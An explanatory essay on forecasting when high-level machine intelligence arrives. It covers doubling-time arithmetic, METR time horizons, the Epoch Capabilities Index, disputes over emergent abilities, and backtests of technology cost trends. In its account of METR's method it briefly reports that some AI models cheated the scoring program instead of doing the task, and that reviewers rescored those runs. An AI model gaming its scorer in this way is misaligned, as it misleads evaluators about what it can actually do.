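# How Reliably Trends and Sudden Jumps Predict the Arrival of High-Level Machine Intelligence

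## How a trend is turned into an arrival date

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a hypothetical stage of artificial intelligence (AI) development at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Trend extrapolation is a widely used way to estimate when it will arrive. A forecaster picks a quantity that rises as AI improves, fits a curve to past measurements of it, and finds when the curve reaches a chosen level, called the finish line. The arithmetic is simple, but people disagree about which inputs to use and whether progress will follow the curve.

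### What would have to arrive

The definition comes from surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used nearly the same wording in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Both teams told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. The standard is very high because "every task" includes wiring a new house as well as writing software, and a machine surgeon that costs ten times as much as a human one would not meet it. But the definition doesn't require anyone to use the machines, so HLMI has arrived once machines could do the work, even if everybody keeps their job.

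Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more familiar term than HLMI and often a less demanding one. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives the companies' definitions: OpenAI means autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A system could meet either definition without being able to do physical work such as plumbing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the machine with one well-educated adult instead of the whole workforce, across ten mental abilities such as reasoning and long-term memory, and leaves out physical skill. Its separate term, Replacement AI, is close to HLMI because it covers machines that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people.

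*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that these definitions measure different things, so a system can meet one and fail another, and more test scores will not resolve the conflict. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 may therefore not disagree with one who expects HLMI in 2045.

They may also be dating different stages. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, separate the date a capability first exists from the date people deploy it widely and the date it visibly changes society. HLMI belongs to the first stage. The surveys also have a companion question about "full automation of labor", meaning the point when machines could do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues describe that question as requiring economic deployment, but Grace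 and colleagues worded it, like the HLMI question, in terms of feasibility.

Many forecasters predict narrower milestones that they expect sooner than HLMI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) does the same for the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. A company could reach both milestones before any robot can wire a house, so deriving a date for HLMI from either forecast requires a further argument about how fast such systems would produce everything else HLMI requires.

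### The calculation

If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, then:

years to arrival = log2(finish line ÷ present level) × doubling time

The base-2 logarithm (log2) of the target level divided by the present level gives the number of doublings needed, and the doubling time is how long each one takes. In an invented example, the present level is 1, the target is 1,000 and the doubling time is six months. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so the trend needs just under ten, or about five years. The table changes one input at a time.

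| Change | Doublings needed | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Present level 2 instead of 1 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Finish line 2,000 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Finish line 10,000 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Finish line 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| Doubling time 3 months | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Doubling time 12 months | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The arrival date is most sensitive to the doubling time, because the wait equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left, while a higher finish line only adds doublings. If ten doublings remain, a doubling time twice as long delays the date about as much as a finish line a thousand times higher. Forecasters can therefore get a usable date from a rough estimate of the finish line, unless that estimate could be off by many powers of ten. The estimate also matters more as the trend gets close to the finish line. With only two doublings left, raising the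 finish line fourfold doubles the wait.

Lifland and colleagues apply the same method to coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They extrapolate uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028. The group's more elaborate model uses an uplift of 32 for the Automated Coder, which would add less than four months to this estimate.

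The choice of curve matters more. At an uplift of 2, growth at Kokotajlo's rate means that uplift itself, without the subtraction, is doubling only about every ten months. If a forecaster assumed that uplift would keep doubling every ten months, it would need 3.3 doublings to reach 20, which would take 33 months and give an arrival date of May 2029. The two forecasts would differ by a year despite using the same current uplift, current growth rate and threshold.

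The doubling time can also change. In the invented example, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 3.3 years instead of five. If each takes 10% longer, they take eight years. Growth with a shrinking doubling time is called superexponential, and over a short stretch of data it can be very hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth.

Forecasters often revise these inputs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a different quantity, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the time horizon required for the Automated Coder milestone from three years to one. By the simple formula, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, and the faster pace shortens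 each remaining doubling by more than a quarter. The group's model is more complex than the formula, but the changes work in the same direction. Together with new data, they moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group considered it unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to that milestone, and if none does, the formula can't produce a date.

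### Trends, jumps and build-ups

Extending a trend assumes that progress will continue at its usual pace. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. One response is to estimate separately how often a technology leaps ahead of its trend. Such a leap is called a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years of usual progress it delivers at once. In the invented example, a three-year discontinuity equals six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement, and cuts the wait from five years to two.

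A forecaster who does not know whether such a leap is coming can assign it a hazard rate, the chance per year that it happens given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the trend will reach the target in five years, and the hazard rate is 5% for a leap big enough to cover all the remaining distance. The chance of arrival before the trend gets there is then 23%. The date with even odds is still year five, but the chance of an earlier arrival may matter more to anyone making preparations.

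The other response to doubts about the trend is to ask what the world should look like shortly before HLMI. Perhaps a transition that large must follow a gradual build-up of visible, compounding improvement. If so, and if nobody can see one, HLMI is some way off. The strength of this argument depends on how likely a visible build-up is before HLMI arrives. Suppose someone starts with even odds that HLMI will arrive within five years, and is sure that no build-up would be visible yet if it were further away. If a build-up would be visible nine times in ten before a near arrival, seeing none lowers the chance of a near arrival to about 9%. If it would be visible only half the time, the chance falls only to 33%.

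AI companies can see how much their own research has sped up long before outsiders can, so a build-up could be under way without the public seeing it.

A jump to HLMI is, by definition, an arrival without the usual warning. Anyone who gives jumps a large probability therefore cannot also treat the absence of warning signs today as strong evidence that HLMI is far off.

### What a forecast date means

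A probability distribution conveys more of what a forecaster believes than a single date does. It spreads the probability over possible arrival dates and can leave some for "never". Grace and colleagues built theirs from three points per person. Some respondents named the years by which they gave HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and others gave their probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to each person's points and averaged the curves. Such distributions usually have a long tail of late dates, and one reason follows from the formula. If the doubling time in the invented example is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 12 months, HLMI arrives in 2.5, 5 or 10 years, so the slow case is five years later than the middle one but the fast case is only two and a half years earlier. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project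 gave another reason in answer to a reader: they expect computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly further out, which spreads the late probability over more years.

The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. In a distribution with a long late tail, the most likely date usually comes before the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post about a scenario from the same group, explains that the story stayed centered on 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, although his median had moved to 2028. A median also doesn't show the spread. In August 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, with a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance only by October 2070.

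A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance should occur. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, and HLMI will arrive at most once. If someone gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and it has not arrived by 2028, that does not show they were wrong, because they said it probably would not happen. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check against. Although a good record on short-term questions is worth having, they also note that it does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event.

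Many forecasts give probabilities that depend on an assumption. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The AI Futures Project had been inconsistent, with some members assuming that nobody would slow AI down while the group's documentation implied an adjustment for slowdowns. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group chose to forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which it thinks is more informative than guessing the odds of various slowdowns. That seems right for readers deciding whether to slow AI down, because they need to know what happens otherwise, but it is not a forecast of what will happen. If a forecaster gives 50% by some date without a deliberate slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown severe enough to rule that date out, the overall probability is 35%. If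 a slowdown does happen, the conditional forecast can't be scored as right or wrong, so it is fair to ask in advance what would count as a slowdown.

### Predicting the next measurement and predicting arrival

A signal that predicts its own next value well can still predict HLMI badly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) extends its trend to software tasks that take a person a month of working time, or 167 hours, but distinguishes an AI that can do these tasks from an AGI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for any task. The paper attributes most of its uncertainty to whether the trend will change and whether the test tasks resemble real work, both of which lie outside the fitted trend. Real work rarely comes with automatic scoring and often involves other people, limited resources and a demand for high reliability.

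In the invented example, a forecaster can predict the next measurement well and still be years off on the arrival date. Suppose the doubling time is 20% longer than the forecaster thinks. The next doubling comes about five weeks late, which is easy to miss in noisy data, but the tenth comes a year late. If the doubling time is exactly right but the finish line is a thousand times too low, every measurement arrives on schedule and HLMI is still five years late. Accurate predictions of the next measurement can't test the finish line, because it isn't used to make them.

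Evidence about jumps and build-ups, unlike trends, is more useful for predicting arrival dates than near-term test scores. A sound estimate of how often technologies leap ahead would improve the distribution over arrival dates but be nearly useless for guessing next quarter's score. If the argument for expecting a build-up holds, its absence also bears on the arrival date, but hardly on the next score. Evidence for one kind of prediction therefore can't replace evidence for the other. Even a trend with an excellent short-range record needs separate evidence for the level it treats as arrival, such as what systems at a given level can do in practical use.

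## Measuring AI progress by test scores, task length and combined indices

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs a quantity that can be measured the same way for many years. Most AI tests don't last that long. Within a few years, and lately within months, the best models answer almost every question correctly, and researchers replace the test with a harder one. To get around this, forecasters can rate tasks by how long people need to complete them, or combine many tests into a single index.

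### Why a single benchmark makes a poor trend line

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score is usually a percentage, bounded by 0 and 100, so it tends to trace an S-curve even when ability climbs steadily. At first nearly every question is too hard and the score hardly moves. Once ability reaches the level of a typical question, the score rises quickly. Near the top, the curve flattens because only the hardest questions and any with a wrong answer key remain. Researchers call a benchmark at this stage saturated.

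Suppose ability rises by the same amount each year and the scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who saw only the first two scores would expect 22% in the third year, while someone who saw only the last two would think progress had nearly stopped.

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of math problems that take experts hours or days, also rose faster than a straight line would predict. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score rose from about 10% in early 2025 to about 25% that October. A straight line through those two points reaches a little over 40% by September 2026, but models had reached 94% by then, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026).

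Joining one benchmark to the next doesn't produce a long trend, because their scores measure different things. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from the 2010s. A forecaster in 2013 might have guessed the speech recognition scores of 2015 from the existing curve, but couldn't have used it to predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018, language models were outscoring people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

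### The dispute over emergent abilities

The scoring rule can also make steady progress look like a jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, smaller versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If AI gains many abilities this way, measurements on today's models won't predict what the next ones will do.

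Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every symbol of an answer is right. If a model gets each symbol right independently with the same probability, then:

chance that the whole answer is right = (chance that each symbol is right)^(number of symbols)

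If a model gets each symbol right 50%, 80%, 90% or 99% of the time, it gets a whole ten-symbol answer right 0.1%, 11%, 35% or 90% of the time. The rise from 50% to 80% is the largest of the three gains in per-symbol accuracy, but it raises the whole-answer score the least. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

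The word "mirage" overstates this finding. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, so someone who needs the right answer still sees a jump. A later paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024), compared models by their loss, which is their average error in predicting the next piece of text, instead of by their size. On several tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scores.

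Some jumps are predictable at short range. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability appeared earlier. They used this result to predict where it would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times more computing power. This warning is useful but short, because the computing power used in training runs has grown about fourfold each year.

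For a forecaster, a smooth score is better for tracking progress, and an all-or-nothing score is often closer to what matters at arrival.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. It devised the time horizon to put easy and hard tasks on one scale. The shortest tasks in the original suite were 66 one-step tasks that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. The longest were research engineering problems on which experts get eight hours. A larger set of problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity fell between these two groups.

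METR first hires people to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. These people are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who already knows the code may need much less.

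Next, METR connects the AI model to software that lets it use tools and act in steps, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs where the model cheated the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

METR then fits a curve to the results. The curve is logistic, the same S-shape as before, and it relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. An equivalent way to write it is:

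chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^s)

The fit sets two numbers, the horizon and the steepness *s*. When task length equals the horizon, the fraction is 1/2, so the horizon is called the 50% time horizon. If *s* is 1, the chance of success reaches 80% at 1/4 of the horizon and 99% at 1/99 of it. A model with a two-hour horizon would then have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 99% horizon of 73 seconds. METR doesn't report the 99% figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

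The method depends on the time a task takes humans being a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. The link is looser for individual tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

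The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Stringing short tasks together does not produce a long horizon. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

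The 80% horizon adds less information than it seems to. METR (2026) warned that the two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a new model starts solving some very hard tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it got no worse at any task.

### From a seven-month doubling to a four-month one

The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit an exponential curve, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. The exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 better than either a linear trend or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

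In January 2026 METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks, up from 170. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the oldest models) |
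| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The forecast depends more on the trend's starting year than on the task suite. With the revised tasks, a trend that starts in 2019 gives a doubling time more than twice as long as one that starts in 2024. By the formula from the previous section, that more than doubles the predicted wait for any given threshold. The longer record averages over more models, but most of it comes from a period when companies trained AI differently.

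*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated the recent pace at about one doubling every three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Its author expected the faster pace to end in 2026 or 2027, when doubling would again take about seven months. Companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. That spending could grow very fast while it was a small part of the budget, but not for long after that.

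It hadn't by November 2026. Early in the year Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists at 16 hours or more; the confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The newest measurement, from November 20, is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and this pace holds, the horizon will reach a month of working time after about two more doublings, in a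 little over seven months.

### How firm the numbers are

The human times are the weakest measurement in the procedure. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite and used estimates for the other 26. Faisal reports that most times in the November suite are also estimates. The strongest models' scores therefore depend on the tasks with the least reliable lengths.

How much errors in the human times matter depends on the kind of error. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves, and the line on the logarithmic plot moves down without changing slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis under many assumptions about the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while horizons changed much more. If the people METR hired were consistently faster or slower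 than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

An error that grows with task length is more serious because it would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that more skilled people may have done the harder tasks, though nobody outside METR can check this. If so, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the published one.

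Even if human task times were measured perfectly, equal proportional increases in task length would not necessarily be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with length, without fixing the relationship in advance. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes in 2023 and OpenAI o1's was about 40 minutes in December 2024, so part of the apparent speed-up in those years may have come from models crossing this easy stretch. That can't explain the fast growth since then, which took place above 30 minutes.

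Results also depend on which tasks METR includes. The January revision cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which produced the faster trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths relevant to the leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity challenges and machine learning problems, which AI companies train on heavily for commercial reasons, so a model's horizon can grow faster than its general ability even if the company doesn't cheat.

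The suite also runs out of hard tasks. To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which left little to limit the estimate from above, and its interval ran from five hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Mythos Preview, it also posted a notice that the suite couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The time horizon was meant to avoid saturation, and it did for about a year. The November suite has more headroom but relies on estimated times for most of its tasks.

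### Combining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with saturation differently. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, takes the scores of many models on dozens of benchmarks and looks for the set of ability and difficulty ratings that best explains them all. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number for ability. Each benchmark gets one for difficulty and one, its slope, for how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is:

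score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

No model has to take every test, as long as some models score between the extremes on both an older benchmark and a newer one.

If two invented benchmarks had difficulties of 120 and 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 would score 73% on the first and 12% on the second. A model with an ability of 150 would score 95% and 50%. On the easier benchmark alone, the gap between the models looks small and can hardly grow. The harder benchmark separates them more clearly, and the program can use the 130 model's scores on both to work out how the two tests relate. As old benchmarks saturate, new ones extend the scale.

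The ECI has no natural unit. Epoch set its scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A score of 170 can't be translated directly into work that a machine can do, and no score obviously marks the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. The index also combines uneven abilities into one number, so a company whose models improved only at math and coding could still raise its score if enough of the benchmarks test those skills.

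Epoch's analysis of the index found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterward. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubled every seven and a half months before April 2024 and every four months afterward, which agrees well with METR's trend. Anthropic's similar index for its own models has recently been rising even faster.

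The agreement makes it less likely that the speed-up is a quirk of METR's task list. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because both measures rely on work that a computer can score, and companies improved most at that kind of work. The April 2024 date is also uncertain, since a break fitted to a few dozen noisy scores could easily be off by half a year. Epoch connected the change with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, months after that date.

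### Work that the measures leave out

METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and a mistake along the way rarely ruins the result. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the graph nearly worthless as a guide to real work. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as unclear goals or scarce resources, and Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The objection is strong against reading a time horizon as hours of employment, but weaker against the trend, because METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly in length.

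OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed real research tasks at the company on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By comparison, METR's formula with *s* equal to 1 and a 40-hour horizon implies about 93% success on a three-hour task.

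After adjusting for vague or impossible requests, Naam turns such data into 80% horizons of about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates derived from the ECI and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because METR's times are for people new to a project. An expert in the field may be up to ten times faster, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose far more slowly than one would expect from the chart.

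Whether real work lags further behind seems to depend on the success rate chosen. A rough fit of the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two groups of tasks puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16 over the same period. The 80% figures are shaky because they lie far below the length of the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the pattern makes sense if agents now complete many long tasks they used to fail but still fail a persistent share of short ones. A company that checks all AI output benefits from the progress on long tasks, but one that wants to leave AI unsupervised has to wait until agents fail fewer of the short ones.

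METR's November update included some tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was still "borderline above the bar" on this task, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgment, because there are so few tasks of this kind and they are measured in grades instead of hours.

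Tasks with long feedback loops are even harder to test. It can take months to learn whether a research direction was good, which is too long for an evaluation that has to finish before the next model comes out. The delay also makes these tasks hard to train on, because reinforcement learning needs a clear and fairly quick signal of success. AI is therefore likely to improve most slowly on the tasks missing from the measurements, and a trend based on the other tasks will tend to predict too early a date for machines that can do everything.

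These measures also omit cost, although HLMI requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people. METR has proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though this estimate is very uncertain. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5% respectively.

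## How far past technology trends have predicted their own future

The trend lines for AI cover only a few years, which is too short to show whether such trends usually last. Many other technologies have longer records. Researchers have collected yearly costs for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and backtested forecasts by using the first part of each record to predict the rest. Costs tended to keep falling at close to their earlier rate, but even a modest error in a predicted cost can shift the predicted date of reaching a given cost by many years.

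### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, based on the cost of building airplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

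Moore's law: cost = a × e^(−r × years)

Wright's law: cost = b × (cumulative production)^(−w)

The constants a and b set the starting level, r is the yearly rate of improvement, and w is the strength of the learning effect.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several rivals on 62 technologies, mostly in chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The data for each technology covered 10 to 39 years of production and inflation-adjusted unit costs. For many past dates, the researchers fitted each formula to the data up to that date, predicted the later costs and measured the error. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted so poorly that the researchers dropped it.

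Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting formulas. They also grew the further ahead the forecast went. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

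The two laws performed so similarly because production usually grows exponentially too, an explanation D. Sahal proposed in 1979. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production doubles every three years. Cost then falls 20% every three years, and nobody can tell from the data whether time or experience is responsible. The laws make different predictions only when production growth changes. If the next doubling takes six years, Wright's law implies that the next 20% fall will take six years, while Moore's law still implies three. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which law was right. A later backtest, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

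Time can therefore predict a trend very well even if something else drives it. That past success offers little guidance about what happens when the real driver slows down.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a trend forecast should expect to be. They describe cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year − drift + shock

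The drift is the average yearly improvement, measured in natural logarithms, so a drift of 0.10 means that cost falls by about 10% a year. The shock is the random surprise in a given year, and K is its typical size (its standard deviation). In a random walk, a bad year shifts the whole future path, so the forecaster has to start again from the new level, whereas under an ordinary fitted line, cost is expected to return to the line the next year.

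If the shocks are independent of each other, then:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The first term comes from future shocks. Each year's shock adds K² to the variance, so τ years add K²τ. The second term comes from not knowing the true drift. The forecaster estimates it by averaging m yearly changes, and this average has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the average by τ to make the forecast multiplies its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, and for longer forecasts uncertainty about the drift adds more variance than future shocks do.

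The best estimate of the drift in this model is the total change over the period divided by the number of years, because the measurements in between cancel out. More frequent measurements can average out measurement error, but they add little information about the long-run pace. AI evaluators can therefore do little to make up for a short history by testing more models each year.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it would be if each year's shock were independent. Shocks tended to persist, as when a shortage of materials keeps prices high for more than a year. The model fitted well once it carried 63%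 of each year's shock over into the next. Farmer and Lafond chose that figure to match the errors, so the size of the errors isn't an independent test of the model, though the same figure worked across nearly the whole range from one to 20 years.

When each forecast used more years of data, up to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they should if each technology had a fairly constant drift. This is some of the best evidence for trend extrapolation in general. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless.

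### From an error in cost to an error in date

Dividing the error in level by the drift gives the approximate error in date. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of 0.10 a year and a K of 0.15 from 33 years of data. For a forecast 20 years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 20 + 400/33, or 32.1. Multiplying its square root, 5.67, by 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 0.85 in log cost, which is a factor of 2.3 in price. Dividing 0.85 by the drift gives a standard deviation of about 8.5 years in the date. A forecast that a price will be reached in 20 years therefore has about one chance in three of being off by more than 8.5 years.

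Overestimating the drift makes the forecast miss by more years than underestimating it by the same amount. The fall forecast to take 20 years would take 27 if the true drift is one standard deviation below the estimate, at 0.074, and 16 if it is one standard deviation above, at 0.126.

The table applies the formula to the same drift and K. The rows with correlated shocks use Farmer and Lafond's 63% figure. Seven years is roughly the length of METR's time-horizon series.

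| Data and shocks | Date error, 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 years, independent | 3.6 years | 5.4 years | 8.5 years |
| 33 years, correlated | 4.7 years | 7.3 years | 11.6 years |
| 7 years, independent | 4.4 years | 7.4 years | 13.2 years |
| 7 years, correlated | 5.7 years | 9.7 years | 17.5 years |

With a short series and correlated shocks, the error 20 years ahead is twice that of the original example. Seven yearly changes also give a poor estimate of K, and allowing for that adds roughly another fifth to the error.

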